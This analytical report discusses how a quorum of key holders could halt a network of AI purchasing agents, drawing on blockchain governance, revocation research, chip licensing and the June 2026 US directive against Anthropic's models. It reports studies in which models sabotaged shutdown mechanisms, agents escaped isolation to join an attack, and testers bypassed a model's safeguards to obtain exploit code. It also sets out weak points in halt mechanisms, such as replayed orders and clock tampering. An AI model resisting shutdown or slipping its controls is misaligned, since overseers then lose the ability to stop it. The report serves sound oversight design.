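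The 5-to-15-minute figure is a design target, so it is weaker evidence than the measured times. The arrangement also depends on limiting the harm the single-signature switch can do. The proposal reserves the switch for one kind of failure, but someone who stole the key could use it in other situations unless the software enforced that condition.

Curve, an exchange, limits what its emergency committee can do. The committee can, for example, stop payments of newly created tokens, but it cannot freeze customers' deposits or withdrawals. The joint office could similarly let one holder stop only new orders above a certain value, and require more holders to stop payments or the whole network.

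### Halts that expire and powers that expire

A time limit can apply to a halt or to the power to order one. Lido, which pools customers' ether to earn rewards, limits both with a program called GateSeal. A committee can use it once to pause certain functions, such as withdrawals, for a fixed period. The program stops working after that use, or after a set date if it goes unused, and Lido's token holders then have to approve a new one.

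The exchange Balancer lost money because its team could pause each pool of customers' money only for a fixed period after launch. The limit was meant to assure users that eventually nobody could interfere with a pool. In November 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in these pools, and nobody could stop the theft from those whose period had run out. A newer generation of pools could still be paused, and a pause contained the losses there after a monitoring service raised the alarm.

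Elem and Talmon conclude that such powers should expire only after the software has met explicit security standards, such as a mathematical check of the code or a long period in which researchers find no critical flaws. That works for programs that rarely change. Purchasing agents often receive new models and tools, so they might never meet the standard, and the office's power would last as long as the agents did. The firms could instead limit the holders' terms by requiring an election every year. The old holders would have to stay in office until the agents accepted their successors' keys. Otherwise, a late election would leave nobody able to halt the agents.

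A group can also give up its power voluntarily. After StakeWise's emergency signers recovered $20.7 million from the Balancer exploit, the StakeWise team started a vote to renounce the power the signers had used. Renouncing it reassures users, but it also leaves the signers unable to use that power in the next emergency.

Maker, the lending system now called Sky, shows the danger of a halt that cannot easily be undone. Its Emergency Shutdown Module was meant to close the system permanently and return people's collateral, but Sky has since abandoned it. Elem and Talmon say such mechanisms are hard to maintain because someone might trigger them maliciously and unwinding positions takes immense effort. They found no major protocol that had carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis. A halt that deleted the purchasing network's agents or cancelled all their contracts would have the same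 drawback, because holders would hesitate to use it on incomplete evidence.

### Withholding permission

Chandra and colleagues make stopping easier than restarting by requiring a larger margin of public support to start an agent than to keep it running. With the earlier margins of 50 and 20, and supporters whose strength is 100, opponents can stop the running agent with any strength above 80, so a close result stops it. Once it has stopped, opposition above 50 keeps it from restarting.

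The agent also stops if support falls below a minimum, even if nobody objects. Low turnout therefore stops the agent, just as it would have kept the money frozen on Arbitrum.

The vote would take effect through a signed licence that the agent's chips check. The licence states how much computing the agent may do and when the permission ends, and the chips stop when either limit is reached. Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority. They suggest dividing the key among several representatives or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent.

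This proposed design would not replace an emergency halt. The vote happens once per period, so if periods were monthly, a fault that appeared on the second day could continue for four weeks. A separate safety check can withhold permission regardless of the vote, but it also applies to whole periods. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause with a formal review, because they think an instant kill switch would discourage companies from adopting the system and invite manipulation. The firms could use such a vote to decide each month which agents may stay in the network, and leave the office to handle sudden faults.

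### A holder who keeps pressing the switch

Rules that make halting easy also make it easy to abuse. Suppose any one of a council's seven key holders can halt a network of AI agents, but four must sign a restart, which takes them an hour. A rival network bribes one holder to sign a new halt one minute after every restart. The agents then run for only one minute in every 61, even though the other six holders want them to run.

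A restart order could suspend the halting power of whoever signed the halt. The bribed holder could then stop the network for only one hour. Three dishonest holders, the most that would still leave four honest ones to restart the agents, could stop it for three hours in total. The agents would need to identify who signed each halt, which favours a multisignature over a plain threshold signature. The office would also need a way to restore the power of holders who raised a false alarm in good faith, or they might hesitate next time.

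Single-use switches like Lido's limit the damage without identifying anyone. The office would need several, in case an attacker used one up just before a real emergency. Suppose three pairs of holders each have a switch that works once, for six hours, and five of the seven holders must approve a replacement. An attacker who captures one pair can stop the network for six hours, but the other two switches still work.

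Honest holders could use all three in turn to keep faulty agents stopped for up to 18 hours. After that, the agents would start again unless the office had a larger quorum to prolong the halt. A firm that still sees a danger after the halt expires can keep its own agents switched off, but it can't stop those of the other 299 firms.

### Halts that nobody ends

Honest holders may also keep a halt in place too long. Each renewal can look like the cautious choice, because they will be blamed if they restart the agents and something goes wrong. Governments have the same problem with emergency powers. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Some Israeli laws may be valid only while the emergency lasts, which gives legislators a reason to renew it.

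South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to extend a second time. The emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension requires a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one requires 60%. The joint office could add a similar stage to its rule that two holders can pause and five can prolong the pause. After the first day, the firms would have to vote on each further week, with a larger majority required each time.

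Rising majorities protect against a small group that wants to keep the agents stopped, but they are less useful if most voters gain from the halt. Suppose 200 of the 300 firms have plenty of staff who can order by telephone, and the other 100 are smaller competitors that depend on their agents. The 200 could renew the halt every week with a two-thirds majority. The firms could guard against this by requiring each renewal to name the remaining fault and the agents it affects, and by releasing every agent the order doesn't name.

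## How an agent would receive and check a halt

At 10:00 on a Monday, a faulty price feed sets off runaway buying by the purchasing agents. By 10:10, two of the joint office's seven key holders have signed an order to pause the network. The order still has to reach 300 firms, pass a check at each one, and stop programs that may already have handed work to other programs. No public network does all of this, but researchers have built and tested several of the steps separately.

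### What the order contains

A halt order can be short enough to read on a small screen. The office's order might contain these fields:

| Field | In this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The 300 firms' purchasing network | Stops anyone from using the order in another network that trusts the same keys |
| Number | Halt 41 | Lets a later restart name the halt it lifts |
| Scope | All agents and their sub-agents: no new orders or payments | Saves each firm from guessing what must stop |
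| Reason | Runaway buying, with a hash of the evidence | Lets investigators check later what the holders relied on |
| Time signed | Monday, 10:10 | Shows how long the order took to arrive |
| End | Monday, 11:10, unless five holders prolong it | Keeps two holders from stopping the network for long |
| Signatures | Two of the seven holders | Proves that the order meets the quorum |

Each signature covers all the other fields, so nobody can widen the scope or move the end time without making the order invalid.

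Perez wants public emergency orders to state their reasons, expire soon unless someone shows a fresh need, and specify who may certify that it is safe to restart. The joint office would struggle to write restart conditions in ten minutes. It could leave them out of the first order and require them in the order that extends the halt, by which time five holders will have had an hour to learn what went wrong.

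### Forged orders and old ones

The program that checks a halt order needs the holders' public keys, the quorum rule, a clock and a record of earlier halts. The signatures let it detect a forged order, but it needs the clock and the record to detect an old order that someone has sent again.

An age limit alone does not stop replayed records. Fernandez submitted one genuine restart record 1,000 times within his program's five-minute limit. When the program checked only the record's age, it accepted all 1,000 copies. When it also stored and checked identification numbers, it accepted the first copy and rejected the other 999. The stored numbers have to survive a reboot, or an attacker could crash the program and try again.

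Agents should accept a halt until its stated end time, but reject a restart more than a few minutes old. Applying the same short age limit to halts would be dangerous because a lost connection can delay them. If a firm loses its connection at 10:05 and regains it at 10:30, a halt issued at 10:10 arrives 20 minutes late, and the agents still need to obey it.

An attacker could still exploit one weakness, by blocking a restart. If the office lifts halt 41 early, at 10:40, someone who controls a hospital's connection could keep the hospital's agents stopped until the halt's end time, half an hour later. For longer halts, the office could publish a signed list of the halts in force, which each firm could fetch by several routes.

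### Delivery is not a stop

Anyone can relay a signed order, so the office can send it directly, post it on public websites and ask firms to pass it on. Using more routes makes the order harder to block. The office also needs to know whether the order has worked.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the withdrawal of an agent's authority into six stages. The issuer records the withdrawal, queues a message, and gets an acknowledgement from a receiver, which then stores the message. Next, every gateway (a program that passes an agent's requests to outside tools and services) has to enforce the withdrawal. Finally, observers confirm that no forbidden action took effect during a set period.

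In a test of whether a stored withdrawal is enforced, eight gateways sat behind two receivers, and the link between one receiver and its four gateways was cut. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the withdrawal, but 112 of 225 test calls still went through and created files or database records. The result was the same in all 60 rounds, and no call took effect when the link worked. About half the calls went through because the cut-off gateways handled 112 of them, so the figure does not show how often such faults happen in practice.

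Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live AI agent that could react to what happened. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, they refused all 31 calls the agent made afterward. When the link was cut, 344 calls went through, and 145 of them changed a file or a database. The agent used an older, small model that completed only four of 60 task runs, so the test is better evidence about gateways than about how a current agent would behave.

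If all 300 firms acknowledged the halt order, the joint office would know only that it had arrived. The office should keep resending it until each gateway confirms that it is refusing requests. It should also ask suppliers whether purchase orders are still coming in, because a gateway can wrongly report success and the office may not know about every gateway.

### Why the check sits outside the agent

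The simplest design would tell the AI model to stop, but the model might not comply. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

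These were contrived tests of models from 2025. In more realistic scenarios that Perez also cites, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, which was among the lowest rates of any misbehaviour in that study. But a halt is for when an agent is not behaving as intended, so it should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez argues that the agent should have no say in whether a valid order applies to it and no way to disable the mechanism that enforces the order.

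The firms can put the check in three places outside the agent: the compute host, which runs the agent's program; the credential issuer, which gives it the digital passes it needs to use accounts and services; and the tool gateway, which forwards its requests. Each stops something different, so the effect of a halt depends on which of them enforce it.

| If this one ignores the halt | and the other two obey, what continues |
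|---|---|
| Compute host | The program keeps running and can use any service that doesn't sit behind a gateway, until its credentials stop working there |
| Credential issuer | A copy of the agent on another host can get fresh credentials and use services outside the gateways |
| Tool gateway | Requests that the agent sent before its host stopped can still go through if the gateway doesn't recheck their credentials |

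A firm that relies on only one of the three leaves larger gaps. For example, shutting down the host does not prevent someone from starting the program elsewhere.

The model often runs on another company's servers. Its provider can stop answering the agent's requests, but instructions the model has already given may still take effect. Cutting the power stops the local machines but can corrupt the logs that investigators need. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, none in force covers servers, chips or the power supply, so the firms would have to create duties for these by contract.

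Agents can also find connections that nobody listed. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages through a shared software store that they were meant only to read. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Someone could also have stopped them at the shared store, so the office's list of enforcement points should include any storage that several agents can write to.

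Some companies now put the controls on separate hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a design by the chipmaker NVIDIA that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA says the design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area. At that speed, almost all the delay in a halt would come from noticing the fault and collecting the signatures.

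### Work that outlives the agent

A hospital's agent reserves 50,000 gloves at 10:05 and leaves a job in the supplier's queue to confirm the purchase at 10:30. At 10:10, a halt stops the agent's program and cancels its credentials. The supplier's system still confirms the purchase at 10:30 because it accepted the job before the halt.

Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this kind of late action in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. The action went through in the two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one run where they withdrew the agent's authority at its source. It failed in the two runs where they also put a barrier at the service that would have carried it out.

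This method gives each grant of authority a generation number. If the purchasing agents are working under generation 8, a halt retires that number, and each supplier's system then rejects anything that depends on it, including queued jobs. After a restart, the agents work under generation 9. Jobs from generation 8 stay blocked unless someone approves them again, so the restart doesn't release a backlog of orders based on false prices.

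Proving that no old work remains is harder. Two suppliers can both truthfully report that nothing is pending while a message is travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent against a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry. Their program reports that the old authority is finished, that it is still active, or that the evidence is insufficient. It never treats a timeout as proof of success, and it can't certify a service that offers no way to inspect or block pending work. The office can order a halt without this proof, but it should have the proof before telling the firms that the danger is over.

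### Sub-agents and shared helpers

A halt also has to reach the sub-agents that an agent has engaged. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system that cancels sub-agents' credentials along with the agent's own. The agent's home server then notifies the businesses the agent deals with. A business that misses the message keeps accepting the credential until it expires, so a missed cancellation can go unnoticed for at most the credential's lifetime.

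The delegation tokens that Dalugoda proposes last for 24 hours by default. A recipient can check one offline with only a public key, a session number and a clock, but has no way to learn that it has been withdrawn. A withdrawn token can therefore keep passing the check for up to 24 hours. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. A rival proposal requires agents to consult a central register before every action, which catches withdrawals sooner but makes every agent depend on that register being available.

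*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revoking authority along a chain of such offline tokens a largely unsolved problem. It suggests limiting how many actions a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. A faulty freight agent that makes 100 bookings a minute could make 500 with a five-minute credential, but only 20 if the credential also stops working after 20 uses.

Shared helpers complicate the cascade. If two hospitals use the same freight agent, halting one hospital's purchasing agent should stop that hospital's shipments but not the other's. The freight agent must not keep the halted hospital's shipments going just by relabeling them as the other's. Zhu and Wang would let a task continue only if a fresh check found that the second hospital's authority alone was enough for exactly the same task.

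The office also has to work out the effects of simultaneous halts jointly. Halting either hospital's purchasing agent alone leaves the freight agent with one valid source of authority, so it need not stop, but halting both leaves it with none, and it must stop. A program that worked out each halt separately and added up the results would leave the freight agent running, which is why *VERA* requires an exact joint calculation. The calculation is simple for a root halt if every permission in the network derives from the office, because one order then removes all of them.

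A cascade can't reach a copy of an agent that never had a credential. Businesses that check credentials would refuse to deal with it, but it could keep running on its owner's hardware and trade with anyone who doesn't check.

### When silence stops the agents

All of these methods need a message to arrive, whereas an expiring permission stops the agents unless the office renews it. Computer scientists have used such time-limited rights, known as leases, since at least 1989. The DNS root's signatures also lapse unless a quorum of officers and staff renews them.

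Suppose the office issues a 24-hour permission to every gateway at 08:00 and 20:00 each day. Just after 08:00 on Monday, a network fault cuts one hospital off from the office but not from its suppliers. At 10:10 the holders sign halt 41, which never reaches the hospital, so its agent keeps buying. The holders later prolong the halt, and the office stops issuing permissions. At 08:00 on Tuesday the hospital's last permission lapses and its gateway stops forwarding orders, 21 hours and 50 minutes after the holders signed the halt. At 60 unneeded orders an hour, the agent would have placed 1,310 in that time. Without the expiry, it would have kept buying until someone repaired the network or noticed the surplus gloves.

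The same rule does harm when nothing is wrong with the agent. If the network fault lasts 30 hours, a healthy agent also stops at 08:00 on Tuesday and stays stopped for about six hours. A shorter permission limits the damage from a missed halt but makes an outage more disruptive:

| Length of permission | Longest an agent can run after missing a halt | Time a healthy agent stops in a 30-hour outage |
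|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 29 hours |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| 72 hours | 72 hours | None |

These figures assume that the agent received a new permission just before the outage and that its gateway has an accurate clock. Anyone who can set the clock back can keep an old permission valid.

The best length for a permission depends on how long a firm can manage without its agent. A hospital with two days' stock of gloves could accept a six-hour permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's powers where a full stop would cause serious losses, so the firms could let an agent with a lapsed permission repeat last week's order for a few essential items.

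With expiring permissions, the agents also stop if too few key holders can sign a renewal, whereas they keep running if too few can sign an ordinary halt order. Stopping is the safer failure when the agents are dangerous, but a shortage of signers can stop them even when nothing is wrong.

If each of the seven holders has a 95% chance of signing on a given day and five must sign, the chance of getting too few signatures is 0.38% a day, which adds up to a 75% chance of at least one accidental halt a year. Renewing a 24-hour permission every 12 hours cuts the yearly chance to about 1%, because two renewals in a row would have to fail. This assumes that the two failures are independent, but a holder in hospital could easily miss both.

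Overlapping permissions don't protect against holders who deliberately refuse to sign. When renewal takes five of seven signatures, any three holders can stop all 300 firms by withholding theirs, and they could use that threat to demand money or a change in the rules. Bad faith would be hard to prove, since a holder who refuses can claim to have doubts about safety.

Requiring only three signatures for renewal would raise the number of refusals needed to five. Three captured holders could then keep renewing the permission, but if a valid halt order always overrode it, they could keep only the agents that had missed the order running. The office should therefore use the signed order as its main way of stopping the network, and the expiring permission for agents it can't reach.

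Holders who are asked to sign every day may stop reading what they sign. They could instead authorise an automatic server for a month at a time and let it issue the daily permissions. But then their refusal to renew would take up to a month to have any effect, unless they could also revoke the server's authority immediately.

### Licences for AI chips

Several proposals would build expiring permissions into the chips that run AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let a national regulator or a treaty body set the amounts and issue the licences, over a network or on physical media. It warns that people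 would try to forge licences, so the signing key would need strong protection.

A licence for a fixed amount of computation lasts longer on a chip that is used less. If it lasts 24 hours on a fully used chip, it lasts 48 hours on one that is half idle. Stopping agents by a certain hour therefore also requires an expiry time in the licence and a clock on the chip that the chip's owner can't change.

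In the scheme by Chandra and colleagues, the chip checks its licence without contacting anyone, and the hardware limits how much computation any single licence can authorise, even one signed with a stolen key. The chip can measure how much work it does but can't detect whether the work is harmful, so people still have to decide that outside the chip.

Fewer proposals say how several parties would share control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines multiparty control of chips as using multisignatures to share the power to begin training one of the most advanced models. That would let a quorum withhold approval for a new training run, but it would not by itself stop agents already working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across each chip so that an owner can't disable the switch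 by tampering with one part. Approval by several independent bodies could be added to the design later.

Chips of this kind take years to design and manufacture, and replacing those already in use would take longer. They would also suit the 300 firms poorly. A chip in a data centre may serve many customers, so stopping it would cut off people who have nothing to do with the purchasing network, and the agents' own programs can run on ordinary computers. Chip licences make more sense as a backstop for large-scale training, or for operators who refuse to obey other kinds of order.

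### Fernandez's signed record for restarting

Once the agents have stopped, someone has to decide whether they may run again. Fernandez calls his record of that decision an Accountability Proof Block. It has three parts:

- **Evidence.** The software records the time and cause of the halt, a unique identification number, a measure of how far the agent had drifted from its expected behaviour, and hashes of its approved settings and its activity log.
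- **Decision.** A named person chooses to resume, refuse or recalibrate, and adds a reason and the scope of the decision.
- **Signature.** The person signs the evidence and the decision together.

The signature doesn't prove that the evidence was true. Compromised software could report a faulty agent as healthy, and an honest person might then sign the restart.

Fernandez tested the k-of-n version, in which several people sign the same record, with three registered signers. He ran each of seven situations 1,000 times. His program accepted all 3,000 records with enough genuine signatures and rejected all 2,000 with too few. It also rejected all 2,000 attacks that used a single stolen key, half of which added a forged second signature and half of which tried to count the same signer twice.

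This shows the code counts signatures correctly in the cases he chose. Running each case 1,000 times adds little, because the program applies the same fixed rules every time. The attacker never tried anything else, such as deceiving a second signer.

The written rule for the k-of-n version also omits the ordinary version's check that rejects a record whose evidence is more than five minutes old. This gives a group more time to read and sign, but the program uses the time stated in the evidence to decide whether a signer was still in office. Someone who had stolen enough keys from former signers could write in a date from before those signers left. The joint office should keep an age limit and make it long enough for the holders to respond, perhaps an hour.

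No people took part in the experiments. In one of them, Fernandez simulated 3,812 halts. The software recovered by itself from 2,012, and the other 1,800 needed a signed decision. A simple rule in the program made those decisions, and under the default settings it approved all 1,800 restarts. The tests therefore can't show how long real signers would take or how often they would approve a restart they should refuse.

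The record governs only what follows a halt. Requiring several signers protects the record against one stolen key, but if someone threatens enough signers into signing, the program will still accept their signatures.

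## Who should hold the shares, and who can compel them

An agent's checking program can confirm that five of seven registered keys signed an order, but not whether five people decided independently or one employer directed them all. Thieves have defeated quorums whose members shared a company, a file or a website, and a government may be able to control several holders with a single letter. The 300 firms therefore have to ask who the holders are, who pays them and which courts have power over them.

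### Five kinds of holder

No halt office has tried out these candidates, so the ratings are judgements.

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Availability | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Low, because they earn money while agents run | Know their own models best | Staff on call day and night | High, because regulators can order the company to act |
| Cloud hosts | Low to medium, because developers are their customers and often their rivals | See the machines and traffic, but not always the purpose | Staff on call day and night | High, and in many countries |
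| Governments | Independent of the firms, but not of politics | Uneven | Duty officers, but approvals can be slow | Ministers can give orders directly |
| Civil society groups | Independent of the industry, but not of donors | Uneven | Few have night staff | Little money for lawyers |
| Elected technical experts | Depends on who votes | High | Most have other jobs | Personal, unless someone insures them |

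Perez points out that developers have legal, financial and reputational reasons to keep their models running. They also design the tests and interpret the results, and the companies that use a model can't inspect it themselves. Some holders therefore need their own access to logs and test results. Otherwise all the holders would depend on one source, as Bybit's signers did. Hospital staff could also help, because they may see surplus gloves arriving before the developer notices anything.

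A cloud host can find faults that a developer has missed. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, found the weakness that led to the June 2026 halt. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, so they could gain from halting a competitor's.

A government agency doesn't depend on the agents for income, but its policy can change quickly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls Washington's approach volatile, after the government imposed and then lifted restrictions on two models in less than three weeks.

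Choosing holders from different groups limits the damage any one group can do. Suppose the firms appoint one holder each from a developer, a cloud host, a public agency and a consumer group, and elect three technical experts. Two signatures start a one-hour pause, and five are needed to prolong it or restart the agents. The developer and the cloud host could together pause the agents, but they couldn't restart them alone or prevent the other five holders from prolonging the pause.

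### How ICANN chooses its volunteers

ICANN recruits its community representatives by application. In 2010 it invited people from the internet community to volunteer and chose 21 of them as Crypto Officers and holders of backup shares. When an officer leaves, ICANN appoints another applicant, who takes over the departing officer's deposit box.

This method is good at finding competent people with no tie to the operator, but the operator still selects the people meant to check it. If a dishonest management could replace two of a site's seven officers each year, it could install the three it needed within two years. The joint office could avoid this by letting different bodies nominate different holders and barring each body from dismissing holders it didn't nominate.

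If key-share holders are elected, the same problem arises with the voters. Arbitrum's token holders elect its Security Council, and its original constitution, from 2023, allowed no more than three members from any one organisation or group of related organisations. Nine of the 12 members must agree to an action, so four can block it, and the limit leaves any one organisation one member short of a veto. A similar limit would suit the 300 firms.

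### Orders to sign and orders not to sign

A court or government can order holders to sign or forbid them from signing. A judge who thinks a halt would breach a contract might issue an injunction against it, and a holder who signed anyway would risk a fine or prison. Bankless reported in 2026 that Arbitrum's token holders voted to release the frozen Kelp money despite a court's restraining order, but such a vote does not protect the people who carry it out.

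How much one government can do depends on how many holders it can reach. Under the two-to-pause, five-to-prolong rule, the limits are:

| Holders one government controls | What it can force | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | A one-hour pause | Nothing |
| 3 or 4 | A one-hour pause | A longer halt or a restart |
| 5 | A pause, a longer halt or a restart | A longer halt or a restart |
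| 6 or 7 | A pause, a longer halt or a restart | All three |

The firms should therefore appoint no more than two holders from any one country, or only one if they also want to prevent a single government from forcing a pause.

Suppose each government has a 3% chance per year of ordering the holders it can reach to obey it. If all seven holders live in one country, there is a 3% chance per year that its government controls every decision. If they live in seven countries whose governments act independently, the chance that enough governments interfere to force a restart is about one in two million, and the chance that enough interfere to block a restart is 0.09%. But a pause needs only two signatures, so the chance of a forced pause falls only from 3% to 1.7%. The chance that at least one holder receives such an order rises from 3% to 19%.

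Spreading the holders across countries therefore makes interference more frequent but much less effective. It also puts them in different time zones, which helps with emergencies at night. However, the office then needs legal advice in seven countries, and its holders may receive conflicting orders. Allied governments may also act together, in which case the calculation would underestimate the risk.

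A holder's nationality, employer and property, as well as their address, can affect which governments have power over them. A government can also ignore the holders and order the firms themselves to stop their agents or keep them running, which no arrangement of keys can prevent.

### The directive of June 2026

The US government went directly to Anthropic. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon's researchers then got around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

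Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export controls unprecedented.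 The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone.

One official told Axios that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had raised national security fears, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. If they were right, every hour of access gave attackers more time to use the bypass.

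Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that it had received only verbal evidence and that the bypass revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

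Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But the government disclosed no specific national security finding, as Perez notes, so outsiders could not compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Lutnick's conditions went beyond the bypass. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on protocols for future models and that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions. Whoever controls a restart can use it to bargain for other things, so the joint office's rules should limit restart conditions to fixing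 the fault named in the halt order.

The halt also raised suspicions about the government's motive, because Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the administration said the directive had nothing to do with that dispute, but the defence secretary publicly linked the two. Nothing published proves that the motive was improper. But one official signed the directive and the government published no evidence for it, so the government could do little to show that the motive was proper.

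### What a quorum would have changed

A quorum of key holders at Anthropic would probably have changed very little. The government could threaten the company with penalties, so it didn't need their signatures. If the holders had refused to halt the models, Anthropic would still have had to cut off access by other means or break the law.

A quorum inside the government might have mattered more. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and the law didn't require them to. A second agency could have asked whether weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic had made that comparison by the evening of June 12, so an independent check might have taken only hours. The second agency could also have pointed out that an order aimed at foreigners would cut off Americans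 too.

But two departments of one government are not very independent, because their heads serve the same president and both might have relied on the same report from Amazon. A quorum that included an outside technical body would have been a better check, though slower and harder to reconcile with secret intelligence.

A threshold scheme would probably have helped most after the first day. One official could have ordered a 24-hour pause, and extending it would have required several signatures and written evidence. Instead, the public lost Fable for 19 days. If the evidence had supported the government, the signers could have kept the model off until Anthropic fixed the fault.

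### What the law requires

The government used export law because no US law on AI gives anyone the power to stop a running system. Most AI rules elsewhere have the same gap. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding stopping requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the EU law, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law cover a system while it is operating.

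| Provision | Who can stop what | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it | No public authority can use this power |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Covers the model's availability, not each running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The recipient can refuse for good cause, and no agency leads |
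| Vietnam, Law on AI | State agencies can require a suspension or recall | In general, only after a serious incident |
| China, 2023 measures on generative AI | Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service | Only if it refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer disables required labelling | The system keeps running for everyone else |

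Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can stop them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state, which the article doesn't define. An agent that orders gloves would probably not count as high-risk, a category that includes systems for hiring and credit decisions. An amendment has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

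Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, using two language models to classify them. In 972 of them (80%), nobody stopped the system. In 632 of these cases, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) for it was missing.

For agents that act with little supervision, the pattern reversed, and the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. That supports a duty to build working switches, but the sample is a poor match for the purchasing network, because 15 of the 30 cases involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The overall finding also depends on a rule that counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

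### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress that would give the missing power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order a proportionate response after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill went to a House subcommittee and has not become law.

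The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent, so one person would hold the power. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

Covered incidents include a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding what it is doing from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The June bypass probably wouldn't have qualified, because it involved people getting around a model's safeguards in a test.

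The purchasing agents might not qualify in time either. Agents that overbuy because of a false price feed are arguably still pursuing the goal their operators gave them. If they cost the firms $2 million an hour, they would take 50 hours to reach the damage threshold. The definition protects companies against hasty orders, but it makes the bill a poor substitute for the joint office.

### One root, many switches or no root

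The argument for a shared root authority is that a fault can spread among hundreds of firms faster than they can negotiate. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. ICANN convened security companies, domain registries and others to contain it, but no member of the group could compel another to act. In the purchasing network, one hospital could keep the false demand going by refusing to halt. A root order backed by a quorum would bind every firm without giving any one company control.

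A root order still depends on the gateways, hosts and credential issuers to carry it out, which weakens this argument. Perez warns that a single authority over all these sites would have to stay in contact with each one, put the steps in the right order and confirm that the stop worked.

He proposes "plural interruptibility" instead. The law would require whoever controls each site to maintain a working way to stop the agent there, and to use it when they receive a valid order. All the companies involved would agree on a plan before deployment. The power to order a halt could belong to someone else, such as a regulator.

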